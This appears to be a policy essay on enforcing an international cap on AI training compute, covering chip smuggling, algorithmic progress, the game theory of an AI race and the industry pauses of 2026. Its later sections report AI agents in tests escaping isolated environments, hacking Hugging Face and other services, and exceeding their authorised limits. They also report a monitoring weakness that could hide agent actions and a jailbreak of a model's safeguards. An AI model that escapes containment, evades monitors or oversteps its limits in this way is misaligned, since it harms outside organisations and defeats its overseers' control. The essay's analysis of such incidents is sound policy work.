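Estimates of smuggling vary widely. *Chip Smuggling* (2026), a post on the blog A Plebe's Site, reports that Epoch AI estimated the amount smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports Epoch AI's view that smuggled chips make up around a third of China's AI computing, and possibly most of it. US officials think the number smuggled exceeds 115,000, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which cites Bloomberg's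 anonymous sources. This uncertainty would be a problem for a treaty, because inspectors could not know when they had found every smuggled chip.

Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, illustrates the difficulty. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request, it could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. For comparison, Grunewald estimates that China had legally received only about 40,000 of the H200 chips that Washington had allowed it to buy since December 2025.

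Enforcement of US limits on AI chip exports to China has been thin. The Justice Department has brought about six smuggling cases, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. Local salespeople, who earn money by selling, often did the checks on buyers, and prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with the smugglers. A firm in Bangkok reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity when Thailand has only a few hundred. Officials think Nvidia should have noticed, but the company told Bloomberg that a start-up's plans for growth in a friendly country are an opportunity and not a "red flag".

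Chinese companies could also get around the controls legally, because the controls covered shipping chips but not renting them. A firm that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in Malaysia. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing.

The US Commerce Department closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing. The limit is equivalent to about 758 H100s, which would take more than four years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to such customers.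 Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

It is too early to tell whether the new rule works. Before the rule, Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity at overseas data centres, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The rule's legal basis may also be weak. The Commerce Department used to advise companies that export rules did not cover renting computing power, and it had asked Congress for a new law on the subject. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the department now appears to be claiming wider authority without that law.

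Smuggling on this scale shows that being rare and expensive does not make chips easy to control, but it is weaker evidence against a treaty than it first appears. The export controls try to deprive a large country of something its companies want, with little help from the governments through whose territory the chips pass. A treaty would make China responsible for registering chips inside its own borders, and Chinese officials can search a data centre in a way that American officials cannot. The treaty's inspectors would also work for a rival government and earn nothing from sales. But the United States would still have to believe that China had declared all of the smuggled chips. If a tenth of Epoch AI's lowest estimate, or 29,000 H100-equivalents, stayed hidden and ended up in one place, those chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 40 days.

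### Small clusters and low thresholds

The number of hidden chips that would matter depends on where governments set the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by satellite, unless someone is deliberately hiding them. Smaller sites are much harder to tell from ordinary buildings. Scher and colleagues agree about the larger sites. They say it is "unclear" whether authorities could find clusters of 1,000, and they expect clusters below 100 to be hard to find.

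A cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, so the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would have to rely on sales records, compulsory declarations, informants and surprise inspections rather than satellites. Above all, it would need governments that wanted to find the chips. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, as Aguirre proposes, would be far easier to police today. Even 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach that limit, and a site large enough to do it in a few months would be hard to hide. A higher cap is easier to enforce, but it permits stronger models, including some that Scher and colleagues consider too risky.

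Developers might also spread one training run across many small clusters connected by the internet. This is slower and less efficient, but Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to do it. He suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size or having intelligence agencies look for these projects. Each measure would make monitoring more intrusive or more expensive.

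### How quickly better algorithms would erode a cap

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training compute, so a cap fixed in FLOP would permit stronger models each year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁶ / *r*ᵗ FLOP after *t* years. An equally capable model would fit under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP once *r*ᵗ reached 100, after log 100 / log *r* years.

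Barnett cites estimates of *r* from 3 to 60. If *r* is 3, the cap would delay the training of models like today's 10²⁶ FLOP models by about 4.2 years. The delay would be two years if *r* is 10 and about 1.1 years if it is 60. After that, anyone with a permitted cluster of 16 H100s could train such a model in two years, and anyone with a modest hidden cluster could do it in days.

The estimates differ so much largely because they measure different things. The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which looked at how well language models up to 2023 predicted text. The higher figures are based on more recent models' scores on tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge, and measure how much less computing a later model needed to match an earlier model's score. They therefore include gains from better training data, better fine-tuning and learning from the outputs of stronger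 models, most of which a measure of text prediction misses. Companies also publish little about how much computing they use, so some of the gap is due to uncertainty.

The highest figures probably overstate the danger to a treaty against superintelligence. Developers can catch up quickly by learning from a stronger model, but they would have no superintelligence to learn from. Progress would also slow if researchers lost the large clusters on which they test ideas. But progress can also come in sudden jumps that don't show up in averages. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own. A similar discovery could make a cap ineffective before inspectors had time to adjust it.

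For this reason, Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. Once researchers have published a method, nobody can make it secret again.

### Released weights

A developer can also undermine a limit by publishing a model. Barnett judges that releasing a dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. Authorities might be able to contain the weights if only a small group had received them, but could not prove that nobody had made another copy. Even a company that never released its model could not prove to a rival state that it had deleted every copy, because developers save many versions during training and spread them across many machines.

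Open-weight release makes AI hard to withdraw, but its effect on limits to development depends on what people can do with the model. A published model that answers questions and writes code doesn't give its users the thousands of chips they would need to train a much stronger one. It might help them find better algorithms, and a model good enough at that would be the dangerous kind Barnett describes. To keep a cap enforceable, a government would therefore have to prevent the release of such a model, and preferably its training, because it could do little after the release.

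### Objections from outside the institute

The draft treaty, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and *The Closing Window* all come from the same institute, which has argued for years that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Researchers elsewhere have raised objections that would matter even to people who share its fears.

Some doubt that training compute is the right thing to limit. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. A small model trained on good data can outperform a larger one, and developers can improve a finished model by letting it work longer on each answer. Scher and colleagues reply that they would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training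 it. This is a fair defence of a compute limit as a stopgap, but it doesn't answer Hooker's point that any particular threshold will soon be out of date. The drafters accept this by letting the technical body change the thresholds at short notice.

Koopmanschap and Barten are sympathetic to treaties, so their doubts can't easily be dismissed as hostility. They think governments could monitor declared chips and track new ones, but conclude that finding hidden chips becomes intractable as the threshold falls. They also find most proposals focus more on chips inside the system than on those outside it. If new chips were tracked well, the search for hidden ones would have to succeed only once, when the agreement began, and old chips would gradually fail or become obsolete. But as the threshold fell, each remaining hidden chip would become more useful to its holder. Koopmanschap and Barten analyse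 only technical feasibility, and they warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop a treaty before the technical limits do.

One such problem is that the draft is intrusive. An American company that wanted to train a model of moderate size would have to let Chinese inspectors into its facility and show officials its code and data. A university department with three ordinary AI servers in one building would fall under the rules. Scientists would face interviews about their work, and some lines of research would be illegal.

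Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised policies of this general kind in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, some months before Scher and colleagues published their draft. They argued that efforts to stop the spread of powerful AI are hard to enforce because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also argued that such efforts would concentrate control of AI in a few hands, which they consider a danger in itself. They would rather make society better able to withstand misuse and accidents.

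Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the monitoring. As safeguards, they propose narrow legal powers, transparency, control by several countries, and preventing inspectors from taking data off site. They note that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts some nuclear research. They mainly argue that the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled a superintelligence would hold far more power than any inspectorate. They respond to proposals for making society more resilient by arguing that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may cost much less to carry out than to defend against.

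These replies are persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Someone who thinks it is decades away, or impossible, has no reason to accept foreign inspectors and bans on research to prevent it. Whether governments could ever agree that it is coming soon depends more on politics and rivalry than on enforcement.

On enforcement alone, premise 4 is false as stated. No government can recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded, but the United States and China together could probably find and stop nearly all training at the scale of today's frontier models. A high cap on training would only require supervising large data centres, but better algorithms and hidden chips might make it ineffective within a few years. A cap meant to last for decades would require restricting research and controlling quite small clusters, which are the parts of the proposal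 that are hardest to verify and that people would resent most.

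## Competition between companies and states, and the pauses of 2026

Even a cap on training that inspectors could enforce well would be useless if the governments that had to agree on it preferred to race. Premise 5 of the objection to restricting AI is that if one company or country stops, others go on. Whether they do depends on what each side wants most and what it expects the other to do. Some practical evidence also came in 2026, when a government forced a popular model off the market and two leading companies interrupted their own training.

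### The race as a game

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to race towards stronger AI or hold back, without knowing what the other will decide. The table scores the four outcomes for one country, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), under two sets of preferences. In each case, the other country has the same preferences.

| This country | Its rival | Score in a prisoner's dilemma | Score in an assurance game |
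|---|---|---|---|
| holds back | holds back | 3 | 4 |
| races | holds back | 4 | 3 |
| races | races | 2 | 2 |
| holds back | races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country most wants to win the race. If its rival holds back, it scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it scores 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and score 2, when both could have scored 3 by holding back. Promises don't help, because each country gains by breaking its own. Enforcement helps if a country expects racing to bring a penalty of more than one point, because holding back is then its better choice whatever its rival does.

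In the assurance game, each country thinks the race is so dangerous that it would rather both held back than win. Each does best by matching its rival, whether by holding back or racing. Neither would want to break an agreement it believed the other was keeping, so they need reliable information about each other more than they need penalties.

The amount of trust this takes depends on how bad it is to be left behind. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. If the scores measure how much a country values each outcome, holding back is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above 1/2. But a country that sees being left behind as a catastrophe, and scores it −5 instead of 1, should hold back only if *p* is above 7/8. So two governments that both want restraint could still race if neither is confident enough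 that the other will hold back.

In reality, countries face this choice repeatedly, which makes mutual restraint easier because a country can punish cheating by racing again, provided that it notices in time. Having more than two players makes restraint harder. The United States is also ahead and would stay ahead if everyone froze development today, so China has less to gain from mutual restraint than the table suggests.

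### Which game the evidence fits

Racing by companies and countries doesn't show which game they are playing, because in both games a player races if it expects its rival to. Better evidence would be whether a player still races when it is confident that others will hold back, or whether it accepts inspections that would expose cheating. Little such evidence exists, so most of the available evidence is what leaders say.

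President Trump talks as if he were in a prisoner's dilemma. In September 2026 he rejected a slowdown because he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China, adding that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. The heads of the AI companies mostly describe an assurance game, in which they would slow down if others did. But their statements are weak evidence of what they would do, because an executive who planned to keep racing would also want his rivals to slow down.

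Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. It gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The example is good evidence against relying on companies to restrain themselves in a competitive market, but not against regulation, since aviation authorities grounded the aircraft for well over a year after two crashes.

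Preferences can also change. If a leader comes to believe that even the winner of a race would probably lose control of its AI, that leader has moved from the prisoner's dilemma to the assurance game, even if the rival has not changed. Incidents that frighten people can therefore make restraint more feasible, and several occurred in 2026.

### How long a leader could pause alone

Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one index of capability. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, by an average of four months. If the leading developer stopped, makers of open models who kept up their pace would catch up in about four months and then overtake it.

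The same data support a longer estimate. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. A follower improving at OpenAI's speed would need about that long to close the gap. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6, a leading Chinese open model from April 2026, is 148 to 159, which overlaps with its range of 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5.

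Several things that the four-month figure does not include would give a leader more time:

- Developers can tune their models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. (Some of that difference may arise because testers often reach Chinese models through outside providers, which can run them badly.)
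- The lag varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months on a test of visual reasoning that uses photos of furniture assembly.
- The comparison is between released models, and a leader may have a stronger one in-house.
- Followers learn partly from the leaders' models, so they would probably slow down if the leaders stopped.

However, an American company's nearest rival is usually another American company. In the spring of 2026, shortly before GPT-5.5 came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 156.6 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 156.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Those differences are well within the margin of error. A company that paused alone could lose its lead within weeks, whatever the makers of open models did.

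Followers also don't need as much compute as the leader. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later with under a tenth of the training compute, though it labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Premise 5 is therefore strong as a claim about one company. If all the leading American companies paused together, they could keep their lead over open models for weeks, and perhaps for several months, but probably not for years.

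### A dropped pledge and a recalled model

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change wrote premise 5 into company policy, and a company in either game would do the same if it expected its rivals to race.

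In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw a finished model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

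Officials had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. It complied, but in a public statement quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?*, it disagreed that such a narrow problem justified "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. Commerce Department researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change.

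The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, according to DW. These interventions are strong evidence that a government can take AI away after people have it. As in Italy in 2023, one company controlled access and obeyed. But Fable 5 was three days old, and its users could switch to Anthropic's older models or a rival's chatbot. The government also restricted who could use two finished models but did not limit the training of new ones.

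### The training pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI then paused parts of its training twice. Anthropic, whose models had breached outside organisations during tests, also paused some of its work.

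| What stopped | For how long | What continued | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | two weeks | smaller training runs and evaluations | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, August: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | still on hold on 18 August, with no end date given | as above | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, summer: outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | several weeks | other training | Anthropic |
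| OpenAI, September: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | services already on the market | OpenAI, with no outside check of its repairs |
| OpenAI, September: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | no end date when reported | work on other models | OpenAI |

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer adjusts it according to how well it did. Models learn to work as agents during this stage, so OpenAI stopped an important part of training but not all of it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and monitor them more closely.

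OpenAI writes that the work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. These are the company's own claims, but they suggest that it accepted a real loss. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still spoke of urgency, telling reporters that OpenAI had to prepare for the same kind of development elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

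Anthropic described its own interruption on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. So the August improvements had not been enough. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had found and restarted training on 1 October.

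It announced this on 23 October, more than three weeks later. The day before, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had reported that their pilot review earlier in the year found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

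OpenAI had also planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model to the public in October. It shelved the release in late September because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision delayed deployment, but it does not show that OpenAI stopped developing the model or its successors.

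### Amodei's essay and the replies

Until September, companies had mostly paused to deal with their own problems. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do far more damage. Many people inside the industry agreed, including the 1,200 employees who signed the 2026 statement on a slowdown.

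The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's plan to limit the pace of AI development without stopping training. Each company would first give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access so they could check whether it followed its own safety rules, even during training. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

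In game-theory terms, the evaluators are the most important part of the plan because they would give rivals some of the assurance that a promise can't. Anthropic committed to letting them in without waiting for anyone else. A company that planned to cheat would have less reason to do so, so if Anthropic keeps this commitment, it is better evidence of the company's preferences than the essay.

The plan's weakness is the time it needs. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Even one year is three times the four-month lag of open models, and longer than the eight-month estimate. He wanted to protect the American lead with tighter limits on chip exports and measures against copying American models. But trying to keep China behind makes it harder to get the cooperation he was asking for.

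His rivals' replies were friendlier than their commitments:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said his company would also admit independent evaluators.
- Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.
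- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, reports Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Musk's version would change little about the race, because companies could keep developing stronger models and only delay their release. Outsiders would also know less about the companies' progress. Zuckerberg's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded more worried two months later. In an essay published on 22 November, he doubted that people could keep control of a superintelligence and urged researchers to leave the industry's "default path".

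Amodei (2026) returned to the subject that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for AI legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had already taken towards them. He argued that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so how to build it matters as well as whether to. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic was still racing towards superintelligence so that it could set an example of safe practice, and that this pushes others to race as well. In the assurance game Mowshowitz is right, because a rival deciding whether to hold back will look at what Anthropic is building before it considers Amodei's essays.

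### What governments said and did

Washington and Beijing both rejected Amodei's proposal. Trump opposed any slowdown. China's foreign ministry objected to Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. It called this "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook" and said that confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI. It did not say whether China would accept restraint on equal terms.

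On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It could make companies more careful and give them some information about each other, but it does not limit how fast they develop stronger models.

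The two governments had agreed a few days earlier to hold what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was due to meet by November. China called talks with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

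By 11 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent was saying that the dialogue existed. He said the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik). It is unclear whether officials held the exchange due by November as a separate meeting, but Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

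Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put this in a written statement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*. Bessent also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. At a summit in the same city, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence.

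These talks are a long way from a limit on training. A channel for reporting accidents doesn't let either country check what the other is building, so it gives them little of the assurance they would need to restrain themselves. Such channels can be a first step, though. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later, but they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

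Trump's administration has also been more willing to restrict AI than his statements suggest. It made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 over a security problem that the company considered minor, without waiting for China to impose a similar restriction. American officials evidently don't think that every restriction will make the country lose the AI race. But they accepted only a short interruption in the use of two models, and a lasting limit on new ones would be a much larger concession.

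### How much the pauses show

The events of 2026 contradict the most literal form of the claim that nobody can stop developing AI once it is in wide use. In September, OpenAI halted its most advanced training while more than a billion people a week were using ChatGPT, and none of them had to give it up. This showed that development can stop while use continues, at least for 11 days.

Optimists can also point out that OpenAI paused twice without a guarantee that anyone else would. The pauses lasted a total of 25 days, about a fifth of the four months by which open models trail the frontier. That is a substantial delay in a close race, and OpenAI would probably not have accepted it if it believed that any delay meant defeat.

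The pauses are much weaker evidence that companies would hold back for the common good. OpenAI had an urgent reason of its own to stop, since its agents had attacked other companies and it told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. An airline would likewise ground a faulty aircraft to protect itself, even if its competitors kept flying. Premise 5 instead concerns a company whose models appear to work and which would have to give up an advantage because of a shared danger. No leading company stopped all its frontier training for that reason in 2026.

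Rivals could not have relied on these pauses either. OpenAI decided what to stop, judged whether its repairs were good enough and told the public about the restart weeks later. If two competitors had agreed to pause together on those terms, neither could have known whether the other had kept its word. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised could change this, but only if they can report their findings without the company's permission.

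Critics suspect commercial motives. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for selling shares to the public, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to expand. Some readers took Amodei's essay as marketing for the share sale, while others thought pacing was nowhere near enough. An established company can gain from a slower race, since it spends less on computing and newcomers find it harder to catch up.

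But restraint could work even if the motive is selfish, because leading companies that profit from a slower pace have less reason to break an agreement. The motive has more effect on which terms they would accept. Companies that wanted to look responsible before a share sale would probably choose audits and safety committees over a cap on training, and the White House accord includes the first two but no cap.

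Premise 5 therefore holds for a long pause by one company, and probably for one by the United States alone. It is less convincing for joint restraint, which nobody has tried. The main obstacle in late 2026 was that the American president said he preferred winning the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, better information about China would not change his choice. If he or a successor came to fear the race more than losing it, the remaining problem would be convincing each government that the other had stopped.
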